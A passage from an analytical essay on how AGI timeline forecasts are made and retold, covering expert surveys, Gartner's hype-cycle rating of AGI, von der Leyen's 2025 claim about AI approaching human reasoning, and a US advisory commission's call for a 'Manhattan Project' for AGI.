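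Omissions are even harder to notice. MIT Technology Review Insights, Arm, AIMultiple and Live Science all left out the 2116 date and the finding that the format of the question could move the HLMI date by 17 years. Each may have had an innocent reason, such as lack of space, but their readers saw a date for human-level AI without the two results that cast most doubt on it.

### Where the researchers were too slow

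The researchers' own forecast for mathematics was much too slow. One of the survey's 39 tasks was to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of doing this within 27 years, or by 2050. Three years after the survey, in November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks proofs by computer, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

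Alpöge says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, so a strict reader could argue that the proof doesn't meet the condition about human input. But few respondents probably expected even this much by 2026.

A more recent group of experts also underestimated the pace of progress, and the question they were asked was less ambiguous. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In August and September 2025 it asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The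 Riemann proof doesn't refute that forecast, which allowed for an early success, but experts who gave 60% for the next 15 years would presumably have given much less for the next 14 months.

There was a hint of this blind spot in 2023, when AI Impacts asked AI researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over. The most common category of answer was "Computer and Mathematical". The researchers thought that work like their own would be automated later than medicine, management or the arts. Three years later, mathematics and programming are two of the areas where AI has advanced fastest.

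This doesn't mean that HLMI will also arrive decades sooner than the researchers expected. Mathematics is unusually easy to train on because a computer can check a proof, and the same researchers predicted that a robot able to wire a new house was 17 years away. Researchers have probably erred in the other direction too, by being too optimistic about many tasks in 2016. Of 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about that year, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, according to the journal version by Grace and colleagues.

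But the record in mathematics does matter for judging the retellings, because a writer who misreports a forecast can end up closer to the truth than the forecast was. For example, AIMultiple's "late 2020s and early 2030s" is a poor summary of its surveys but may still prove accurate.

### What experts said in 2026

Readers who want a newer figure than 2047 can use the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which answered a question about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to Dilmegani, 205 experts took part, along with 52 superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The details are in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

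- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year in which this would happen if it did. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming that it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

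The second answer depends on the first, which makes the result easy to misread. To get the overall chance of AGI by 2050, one has to multiply the 50% by the 80%:

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall figures are rough, because multiplying the medians of two separate answers doesn't give an exact result. By these figures, the chance of AGI reaches 50% around 2057, seven years later than the published median. The institute itself dropped the condition in a heading that mentioned "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". AIMultiple kept the condition but left out the 80%.

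The panel's date is later than the 2047 from 2023, which is not good evidence that experts have become more cautious, because different experts answered different questions. Of the 277 who answered in the second wave, only 63 were computer scientists, and the largest group was 97 researchers from policy think tanks. The panel's AGI excludes physical work and can cost more than a human worker, so in most respects it should arrive before HLMI. But a panel may take several years to agree that AGI exists, which could push the date back.

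*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, objected to an earlier question in which experts chose among three scenarios for 2030, because even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI. The 2026 question doesn't have that problem.

The survey's short-term forecasts give a better idea of the experts' accuracy. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete with 80% success, judged by how long they take a human expert. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress the experts expected over eight months had happened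 in less than three weeks. The experts gave their dates for AGI during the same weeks, and the institute has not yet had a chance to show how the autumn's results in mathematics changed those dates.

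## Gartner's estimate that AGI is more than ten years away

In both 2024 and 2025, the analyst firm Gartner rated AGI as more than ten years from mainstream use on its hype cycle chart, and it steered clients towards nearer concerns such as data, governance and cost. Readers who don't know the chart's rules can easily mistake the rating for a forecast of when someone will build AGI.

### How the hype cycle works

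The chart's vertical axis measures expectations. The horizontal axis relates them to a technology's proven value over time, according to Gartner's *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), the Chinese listing for that year's AI edition. The curve shoots up, drops, then climbs slowly and levels off. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) defines five phases:

1. Innovation Trigger: a breakthrough or product launch attracts the media and the industry.
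2. Peak of Inflated Expectations: enthusiasm runs ahead of results, and failures outnumber successes.
3. Trough of Disillusionment: the technology disappoints people and goes out of fashion.
4. Slope of Enlightenment: a growing range of organisations work out what it is good for.
5. Plateau of Productivity: the benefits are proven, and roughly 20% of the target audience has adopted the technology or is adopting it.

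Gartner's definition of the peak adds that "the only enterprises making money are conference organizers and content publishers." Gartner is both.

Gartner places each technology on the curve and separately rates how long it will take to reach the plateau: under two years, two to five, five to ten, or more than ten. The position on the curve reflects current expectations, so a technology can move backwards while its rating stays the same.

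Analysts assign both by judgement. They draw on surveys, client conversations and vendor briefings, but Gartner describes its publications as opinions, not statements of fact. Pieter den Hamer wrote the 2024 entries for AGI and for embodied AI, which developers train together with the body or sensors it will use. He called both technologies "embryonic" and estimated that each had reached under 1% of its potential market. Yet he placed embodied AI two to five years from the plateau and AGI more than ten. The distinction may be sensible, but it rests on his view of the two fields, since their measured adoption was the same.

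Gartner also applies the 20% threshold loosely. In 2024 it put sovereign AI (governments' efforts to rely less on commercial AI) at the peak, although 20% to 50% of the target audience had already adopted it. In 2026, as Hwang reported for the Korean outlet Digital Today, Gartner judged that none of 30 generative AI technologies had reached the plateau, even though more than half of the target market was already using some of them.

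### Comparing the rating with a leader's date

Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. Suppose Google releases AGI in June 2030 and Gartner's target audience is 10,000 large companies. The companies run trials and negotiate contracts and insurance, and 2,000 of them are using or installing AGI by June 2035, which brings it to the plateau. Both forecasts would then be right, because Gartner said in June 2024 that AGI would take more than ten years to reach the plateau, and it took eleven. A slide presenting "2030" and "after 2034" as rival forecasts would be misleading, since they don't conflict.

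If companies needed only two years to adopt AGI, it would reach Gartner's "Plateau of Productivity" in June 2032, and the estimate of more than ten years would be wrong. The rating combines a guess about when AGI will be invented with a guess about how long adoption will take, and readers can't separate the two.

Gartner's "more than ten years" rating has no upper limit, so a technology 11 years away and one 80 years away both get it. The lower limit moves every year, since the rating meant after June 2034 in the 2024 edition and after June 2035 in the next one.

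Den Hamer did address invention in the text of his entry, writing that AGI was "unlikely to emerge in the near future". He thought that more data and computing power were unlikely to fix AI's unreliability and limited reasoning, "let alone to achieve AGI". This conflicts with what Altman and Amodei wrote later that year, although "near future" is too vague to check.

### AGI on the chart from 2022 to 2026

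Gartner publishes many hype cycles, including one for AI and one for emerging technologies in general. It listed generative AI on the emerging technologies chart in 2020 but left it out in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Agents Debut Atop Gartner 2025 Hype Cycle for Emerging Tech* (2025). Generative AI was back in 2023, two to five years from "transformational benefit", according to APMdigest's *Gartner*. AGI was probably on the AI chart by 2023, since Gartner did not name it among the new entries for 2024.

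The rating is clear for the next two years:

| Chart | AGI | What Gartner emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| AI, June 2024 | More than ten years, "embryonic" | Combining generative AI with other techniques |
| AI, June 2025 | More than ten years, "embryonic" | AI agents and data fit for AI |
| Emerging technologies, August 2025 | More than ten years, further back than in 2024 | AI agents and machines that act as customers |
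| Agentic AI, April 2026 | Not listed | Agents, with their security, governance and cost |
| AI, 2026 | Not mentioned in the public summary | Control and cost |

In 2024 Gartner rated 13 technologies "transformational", its highest level of benefit, and AGI was the only one it placed more than ten years away. Its definition required AGI to accomplish any intellectual task that a person can, and to achieve goals in real or virtual environments at least as well as people do. According to Spotlight AR's *Key Findings from the Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), Gartner defined AGI in 2025 as AI that matches or surpasses people across all cognitive tasks, and still called it "currently hypothetical".

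Gartner kept its estimate for AGI at more than ten years in August 2025, so AGI's backward move that month did not mean that Gartner expected it later. Gartner was still willing to shorten other estimates, and in the same edition it moved machine customers from more than ten years to between five and ten. Gartner (2025) also listed AGI and humanoid robots under a theme it called "hypermachinity", so it was still telling innovation managers to watch AGI.

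On 1 October 2026, Gartner (2026) published a summary of the new AI edition that doesn't mention AGI. This is weak evidence that Gartner dropped AGI or changed its rating, because the text of Gartner's (2025) press release for the previous edition didn't mention AGI either, even though AGI was on that chart. The full edition is for clients. The summary shows what Gartner wanted the public to notice in a year when several technology executives announced that AGI had arrived.

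### Academic tests of the curve

Den Hamer put AGI in the first phase of Gartner's hype cycle. But he also described "massive media attention", unrealistic expectations and a great appetite to invest, which sound like the peak as Gartner defines it.

*Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach* (2010), a conference paper by Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer, followed technologies through several years of Gartner's charts and found significant inconsistencies. It also traced the hype cycle to two older ideas, a bell-shaped curve for excitement, which rises and falls, and an S-shaped curve for a technology's maturity, which mostly rises. Gartner combines them into one line, which works tolerably well when excitement comes first and maturity follows within a few years. AGI had enormous excitement and no product, and a single point on the line can't show both the excitement and the lack of maturity.

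Steinert returned to the subject with Ozgur Dedehayir in *The Hype Cycle Model* (2016), a review of the published research. They found that some technologies had gone through something like the peak and trough and others hadn't. Researchers had also measured expectations in different ways, which made their results hard to compare. This undermines the curve as a law of how technologies develop, but is less damaging to the AGI rating, which an analyst could have reached without the curve.

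Pollock and Williams were more interested in how analysts' predictions affect a market than in whether they come true. Their 2010 study calls firms like Gartner "promissory organizations". Such firms influence a market partly by naming it and listing the products that belong in it. Buyers then compare the listed products, and vendors try to get theirs listed. Spotlight AR, for example, advises vendors to use the hype cycle to align their "product strategy and messaging" with the market.

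AI agents are a recent example. In a Chinese overview of its 2026 charts, Gartner complained that vendors were relabelling older automation tools as "AI agent development platforms", a practice it calls agent washing. Gartner didn't create the fashion for agents, but its own chart has a category with that name, so a vendor with an old product had good reason to want the label.

### Cancelled projects and rising costs

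In its best-known warning about agents, Gartner forecast in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value and inadequate risk controls. It repeated the figure in October 2026. Gartner also forecasts, in the Chinese overview, that over 70% of companies' agentic projects will fail by 2029, mainly because of agent washing.

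Neither figure is strong evidence of how fast AI is improving, or even of how widely companies will use it. If 1,000 companies each started five agent projects and cancelled two, 40% of the projects would be cancelled, but every company would still be using agents. A cancellation rate should also be compared with the rate for ordinary software projects, many of which fail too.

The warnings were still useful to a buyer. In *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, Gartner put agentic AI at the peak and told clients that fully autonomous agents were not ready for most business uses, when only 17% of organisations had deployed any agents. The October summary described the main question of 2026 as whether a company can account for what its AI is doing and what it costs. Gartner recommended software that detects plausible but wrong outputs, and controls on who and what an agent can act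 for. To limit costs, it suggested matching the model to the difficulty of the task and setting budgets that cut off a session when it costs too much.

Gartner's analysts repeated the message all year. In June they urged IT leaders to work on data quality and staff skills instead of chasing the latest models, according to Computer Weekly's *Gartner warns AI model advantage is shrinking* (2026). In September, Daryl Plummer and Kristin Moyer said at Gartner's symposium that neither AI nor its main developers were mature enough for corporate use, according to ServerNews' *Gartner* (2026).

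In October, Gartner (2026) warned that if companies building data centres kept spending at the current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure could be at risk of a write-down by the end of 2030. The owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by then to cover their announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. A system that could do most office work might bring in that much, so the warning would worry clients who expected AGI by 2028 much less than those who believed Gartner's estimate of more than ten years.

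### Who gains from a distant AGI

Gartner's long estimate suits its business, because a client who expected one system to do every cognitive task by 2030 would have less reason to pay for advice on 30 separate AI technologies. The estimate doesn't hurt vendors of present-day products either, and some use the charts as marketing. A copy of the 2024 AI edition carries a banner for VMware Private AI, a product for companies that want to run generative AI privately. The software company Hyland gives away the 2026 agentic edition and promises in its *2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle™ for Agentic AI* that the report will help readers see which tools are "most likely to pay off the soonest."

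But Gartner took a different tone when advising companies that build AI. In August 2025, the month AGI moved backwards on the emerging technologies chart, its analyst Dave Aron published *Tech FutureSight*, a note for product leaders subtitled "Wicked Intelligence Will Decide Who Wins the AGI Race". Wicked problems are tangled, changing ones such as climate change. Aron (2025) called solving problems beyond human cognitive abilities the true benchmark of progress toward AGI. That is a much higher standard than den Hamer's, which was to match people.

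A later guide for vendors, Gartner's *2026年12大颠覆性趋势* ("12 disruptive trends for 2026"), predicts that vendors will move their investment from AGI to wicked problems by 2030, and advises them to do so. It describes these problems as beyond both people and AGI. A few months earlier, Aron had treated solving such problems as a measure of progress toward AGI. Den Hamer had complained in 2024 that vendors' definitions of AGI "vary greatly", but Gartner's own definitions did too.

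### Whether the rating was too slow

Gartner's predictions about deployment have held up fairly well. It expected companies to struggle to get value from generative AI, and McKinsey reached a similar conclusion in 2026. Its forecast about agents runs to the end of 2027. Gartner has been less good at predicting which technology would matter next. It omitted generative AI in 2022, for example.

Den Hamer's doubts about AI reasoning now look mistaken. He listed "limited reasoning capabilities" among the obstacles that deep learning would not easily overcome, but within two and a half years AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, in a proof that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified. He was partly right about method, though. He wrote that developers would have to add other approaches to current AI, and much of the progress in reasoning came from new kinds of training as well as from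 bigger models.

Gartner's 2024 rating can't be proved wrong yet, since it allows AGI to reach the plateau at any time after June 2034. It would be wrong only if someone built AGI and a fifth of the target audience adopted it before then. Generative AI gives a rough idea of how long adoption takes. Gartner judged that none of its varieties had reached the plateau three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. If AGI took four years, a company would have to release it by June 2030 to prove the rating wrong. Several company leaders expect AGI by then, but the median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039.

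AGI might also spread faster than earlier software. A system that can do any remote worker's job could presumably handle much of its own installation and staff training, which account for much of the time adoption takes. But it couldn't settle who is liable for its mistakes. In 2024, "more than ten years" was a defensible guess about when AGI would reach mainstream use. It looks less defensible now, mainly because progress since then has made an early invention more likely.

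The bigger weakness for a company making plans is that the rating gives no probability that AGI will arrive early. A client who thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2030 and one who thinks there is none could both agree with Gartner. In November 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that miscalculating AI strategy and losing out to competitors because of AI were new entries in the top five of its own quarterly survey of emerging business risks.

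## Timeline claims in Brussels and Washington

Politicians also repeat AGI forecasts, and they rarely have to name their sources. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that the EU expected AI to approach human reasoning "already next year". After a request for documents, the Commission named four people whose views the claim was based on, three of whom run companies that sell AI models or chips. In Washington, a congressional advisory body called for a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI, but the source of that idea is much harder to trace.

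### One sentence in a budget speech

The Commission proposes the EU's laws and its seven-year budget. *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), given on 20 May, focused on the budget and included only a few lines on AI. Von der Leyen complained that officials had designed the current budget in 2019 and 2020, for "a world which no longer exists". Out of every €100, €90 had a fixed purpose from the start, and the flexible parts were worth less than €4. She wanted the next budget to adapt faster, and gave AI and natural disasters as examples of things nobody could plan for so far ahead.

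She said that when the EU negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050," but that the EU now expected it in 2026.

Her case for flexibility needed only the first half of that comparison. Expectations about AI can change a great deal within seven years, and that is true whether AI approaches human reasoning in 2026 or 2036. She could have cited the AI Impacts surveys, in which researchers' median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, which would have supported saying that it "could" arrive by then, but not that "we expect" it to.

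She didn't say whose forecast 2050 was. The date is plausible for the time and close to those McKinsey's experts gave in 2017 for reasoning and language. But many mid-century forecasts were about machines that could do everything people do, which is harder than approaching human reasoning. If her two dates describe different events, that difference accounts for some of the 24 years between them.

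Von der Leyen had made a more careful version of the claim three months earlier. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she told the Paris summit in February that "some expect" models that approach human reasoning "within a year's time". By May "some" had become "we". The Commission's statements on the subject changed like this over the year:

| 2025 | Who expects it | What they expect | When |
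|---|---|---|---|
| February, Paris speech | "Some" | Models that approach human reasoning | Within a year |
| April, AI Continent plan | Not stated | A leap towards AGI | The next generation of leading models |
| May, budget speech | "We" | AI that approaches human reasoning | 2026 |
| November, spokesperson | "We" | Faster progress than older forecasts suggested | No date |

### Where the date came from

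The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind the remark and waited about three months for an answer. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature. The experts it named were Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang, Sam Altman and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montréal.

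Most accounts of the disclosure leave out Bengio, who complicates the story because he is an academic and doesn't run an AI company. Even so, three of the four people on the list are chief executives, which makes it a strange way to represent scientific opinion. Most respondents to the AAAI's survey, published the same year, doubted that scaling up current methods would yield AGI.

The executives' best-known forecasts don't support the remark very well either. Only Amodei had mentioned 2026, as the earliest date for "powerful AI", and Huang's and Altman's dates were years later. If the Commission was relying on those forecasts, it presented one man's earliest date as what the EU expected, much as Popular Mechanics did in its headlines about the singularity. But AI that approaches human reasoning would be far less capable than "powerful AI", so it is reasonable to expect it sooner.

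There is also some doubt about when the Commission found its sources. At least one link in its answer came from ChatGPT, and the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that the ICCL wanted public bodies to disclose any use of generative AI in public documents, even if staff had checked the output. The Commission replied that it had guidelines and its own GPT tool, and that "there is always human oversight."

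The complaint was about transparency, but the link also bears on where the remark came from. If staff used ChatGPT to look for support after the ICCL's request arrived, the four names show how the Commission defended the remark, but not necessarily why von der Leyen made it. A speechwriter might have picked up "next year" from a briefing, a newspaper or a conversation at the Paris summit. The disclosure is good evidence that the Commission was willing to cite company leaders on AI timelines, but weaker evidence that those leaders changed anyone's mind.

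### The scientists' letter

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. It had 73 signatories that day, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 by the end of the week. The signatories included computer scientists, psychologists, sociologists and ethicists, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*.

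The Czech blogger peberanek reproduces the main paragraphs in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). The signatories called her remark "unscientific and inaccurate" and described the executives' claims as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They wrote that the Commission president, by repeating these claims without independent checks, undermined Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge and fed a speculative bubble. They also thought it would make it harder for Commission staff to judge what AI vendors told them while the Commission was supposed to be regulating those vendors. They asked her to retract the remark, evaluate marketing claims about AI diligently and seek impartial scientific evidence.

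The point about regulation is the strongest. A medicines regulator listens to drug companies, which know their products best, but it doesn't present their sales forecasts as its own view. The Commission is also a customer, having paid Amazon Web Services and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025). Kris Shrishak, a fellow at the ICCL, and Abeba Birhane, who runs an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, defended the letter a week after it came out.

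The signatories asked too much when they objected that the executives' statements did not rest on "empirical evidence and formal proof". Nobody can formally prove when a technology will arrive, and surveys of researchers rest on judgement too. The claim about the bubble is also hard to believe in this case. Investors had heard directly from Altman and Huang for years, and one sentence at a conference on the EU budget is unlikely to have made them pay more for AI shares.

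### "Not guessing the future"

The Commission did not retract the remark when the letter appeared. A spokesperson said it was not predicting human-level AI the following year. The spokesperson said AI was progressing faster than forecasts from up to a decade earlier had suggested, so plans should leave room for change instead of relying on them. Responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios" and "not guessing the future", the spokesperson added, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

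The spokesperson was right that von der Leyen had never mentioned human-level AI. She had said "approach", and some of the coverage that criticised her for exaggerating also exaggerated what she had said:

- MLex's summary had her claiming that AI "would reach human-level reasoning by next year".
- L'Indipendente put "reached" inside the quotation marks of its Italian translation.
- The National quoted her correctly, but the headline and opening paragraphs of Combs (2025), *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, described the remark as one about AI that surpasses people.
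- A columnist at the Irish trade site TechCentral.ie asked, "Superintelligent AI? Really?"

The spokesperson's reply is also a fair account of the argument in her speech, but it doesn't fit the sentence that caused the trouble, "We expect this to happen already next year." That sentence gives one scenario and one date, and someone preparing for several scenarios would have mentioned the others.

Some people who follow AI forecasting were more sympathetic to the remark from the start. They read it as a general update towards shorter timelines, based on what experts were telling her, and thought "approaching" human level was reasonable wording. This reading has considerable merit. Forecast dates had moved decades earlier, and an official still planning for 2050 in the spring of 2025 would have been ignoring good evidence, though rejecting 2050 does not by itself justify expecting 2026.

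### AGI in the AI Continent plan

A better test of influence than speeches is whether the EU spent money or made rules because it expected AGI soon. Critics think it did, and point to the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan*, published in April 2025, six weeks before the budget speech. In it, the Commission wrote that it expected the next generation of leading models "to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", but gave no year and cited no one.

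The Commission described AGI there as capable of "tackling highly complex and diverse tasks, matching human capabilities". That is close to Altman's definition in *Three Observations*, published two months earlier. The similarity may be a coincidence, since most loose definitions of AGI sound alike.

The day after the plan appeared, Shrishak (2025), in *The EU AI Continent Action Plan*, singled out this sentence as the new element in EU policy. He thought the Commission had accepted wholesale the terms "AGI" and "frontier models", which OpenAI, Anthropic and people worried about existential risk had promoted. PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, concluded that the Commission saw the EU as a potential leader in the race to AGI, but PISM doubted that the plan would make the EU more competitive.

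The sentence about AGI appears in the plan's case for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training advanced models. The best of the EU's existing "AI factories" had up to 25,000 advanced processors, and each gigafactory would have more than 100,000. Von der Leyen had announced the money in her Paris speech, where she also first talked about human reasoning. The EU would add €50 billion to the €150 billion pledged by industry and investors, and the Commission later specified that €20 billion of investment would go towards up to five gigafactories.

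The plan's mention of AGI is suggestive, but the project doesn't seem to have depended on an AGI date. The Commission's other reasons for building gigafactories were that new models need more computing power, that Europe depends on foreign suppliers, and that the pandemic had shown how risky such dependence can be. Those reasons apply equally well if AGI is thirty years away.

The law that followed is similar. An amendment that took effect on 20 January 2026 allowed the EU's joint supercomputing body to support gigafactories, according to the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026). In the recital explaining why the change was necessary, the European Union argued that the next generation of models would need at least three to four times as many processors as the most powerful AI factories had. This argument is about computing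 power and includes no date for human-level AI.

If the Commission had expected AI to transform the economy in 2026, it would also have been odd to give the gigafactories a legal basis only that January and build them afterwards. A year into the plan, the EU had 19 AI factories, and the gigafactories were still being planned, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. Facilities like these make more sense for a government that expects to need computing power through the 2030s.

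AI companies may also have influenced the plan by arguing for years that better AI comes mainly from more computing power, a view the Commission accepted. Shrishak objected that smaller models trained on less but better data can be enough for many purposes, and that the Commission had ignored them. If he is right, the EU will have adopted the companies' expensive approach to building AI, whatever it believed about when AGI would arrive.

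The spending and electricity use that Shrishak and Birhane list in their later article also follow mostly from that idea. The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and 48% of the electricity in the Dublin and Meath area in 2023. Shrishak and Birhane also mention that GPT@EC, the Commission's own generative AI tool, should cost about €7 million over three years. None of this shows that von der Leyen's remark cost taxpayers anything. The Commission's cloud payments of nearly €200 million, for example, date from before she made it.

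The Commission had plenty of reasons unrelated to AI to want a more flexible EU budget. Von der Leyen's speech also covered the pandemic, the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, floods in Italy and an earthquake in Croatia.

### How the forecast turned out

AI did approach human reasoning in 2026, at least in subjects where answers can be checked. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November took reasoning that very few people could manage, and Levent Alpöge said Claude outpaced him near the end. Von der Leyen had not forecast that AI would match people at everything, so its weaknesses in memory or social skills don't contradict her forecast.

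She had set a fairly easy test, though, because "approach" has no threshold. OpenAI's o3 model had already solved some extremely hard mathematics problems by the time she spoke, so someone could have argued that AI was approaching human reasoning that day. A stricter reader might want AI to reason as well as people do about a family quarrel or a badly run office, and could still say it isn't close.

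Even so, the signatories called her remark "inaccurate", but on any ordinary reading it has proved more accurate than the 2050 date it replaced. In its summary of the letter, CADE also said that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. That claim was already too strong in November 2025, because the first reasoning models had been out for more than a year and were improving quickly.

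The letter's complaint about sources doesn't depend on how the forecast turned out. A poor method sometimes gives the right answer, and the same executives have been wrong about other dates. Amodei, for instance, predicted too early a date for AI writing code. A government that relies on company leaders for its dates will tend to err in the companies' favor.

Other European politicians have relied on them. Shrishak and Birhane quote Karsten Wildberger, Germany's minister for digitalisation, who said that machines now surpass humans in "what previously made us unique: our intelligence". They write that he gave no evidence and endorsed Huang in the same speech.

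The Commission has since gathered advice more widely. It says its AI Office set up an Expert Forum on Frontier AI, which met to assess where AI is heading and what the EU should do about it. If the members are independent, this is the kind of advice the signatories wanted, but the Commission hasn't presented the forum as a response to their letter.

Von der Leyen continued to stress the pace of AI. At the G7 summit in June 2026, she wrote that AI was developing exponentially, according to ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. In her State of the Union address that September, she called for "pacing" the development of the most advanced models and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

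So within 20 months the same politician had used fast progress in AI to argue for building more of it, for a looser budget and for slowing the leading developers down. A short timeline doesn't by itself determine what a government should do. Von der Leyen also still relied on the companies when she backed a slowdown. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU planned to convene AI labs to discuss how public authorities could help them with the pacing. She could hardly have left the labs out, because they would have to slow down.

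### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on how economic relations with China affect national security. In November 2024, its top recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, according to The Washington Times (2024).

The commission defined AGI in two ways. As MeriTalk reported, AGI would be as good as or better than people "across all cognitive domains", and it would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that matched an average office worker at everything would meet the first definition but fall well short of the second. Closing that gap could take years of work and a great deal of public money.

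The recommendation gives no date for AGI, but a crash programme only makes sense if AGI is fairly close. Because the commission never stated this timeline, it is harder to dispute than von der Leyen's claim, which critics could check in 2026.

The comparison with the bomb also overlooks the difficulty of judging when an AGI programme has succeeded. Physicists had split the uranium atom before the Manhattan Project began, they had a fair idea of what a bomb had to do, and a successful test would be obvious. With AGI, officials would have to decide what counted as success, and the companies receiving the money would have their own views on the question. A commenter in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), an online discussion of the report, pointed to a clause that would give multiyear contracts and funding to "leading artificial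 intelligence, cloud, and data center companies".

One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells AI to the US military. He told Reuters that countries that are "first to exploit periods of rapid technological change" can often shift the global balance of power. That is a reasonable lesson from history, but it isn't evidence that AGI is near or that China is racing to build it. Helberg's job doesn't show that he was wrong, either. People who advise defence companies are often sincerely worried about China, and Congress set up the commission to look for threats.

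Critics called the evidence for an AGI race weak. The commission wrote that the United States and China were "neck and neck" in critical and emerging technologies in general, with one country or the other ahead depending on the technology. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* repeated the phrase, but the commission's sentence doesn't compare the two countries' progress towards AGI. Supporters of AI safety objected that an arms race is about the least safe way to develop a dangerous technology.

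The Decoder's headline also misidentified the commission as "US Congress". Congress hadn't pushed for anything. It had received the commission's report and is free to ignore all 32 recommendations.

### What Washington did next

The Trump administration adopted the idea of a race but not the AGI programme. In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which covers innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* approves of most of the plan but calls that opening "Full Racing Mindset".

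The White House's plan for winning the AI race did not deal with AGI, according to Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025), an opinion article that called this a serious omission. The article argued that the government should study how AGI and superintelligence would worsen the "black box" problem, meaning that people often can't tell how an AI system reached its answer. In Brussels, by contrast, the Commission put AGI into a plan for computing centres that didn't need it.

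The Manhattan Project comparison returned in November 2025, when President Trump compared the urgency and ambition of his new Genesis Mission to the wartime project's in the executive order launching it. The mission is a Department of Energy programme intended to speed up scientific research using AI and the national laboratories' data and supercomputers, not to build AGI. Congress took a smaller step in its defence act for 2026, requiring the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI, including AGI.

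American politicians were talking about an AI race with China long before November 2024, and people have proposed Manhattan Projects for other goals, such as clean energy and curing cancer. Not all of this, then, originated with the advisory commission.

### "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027"

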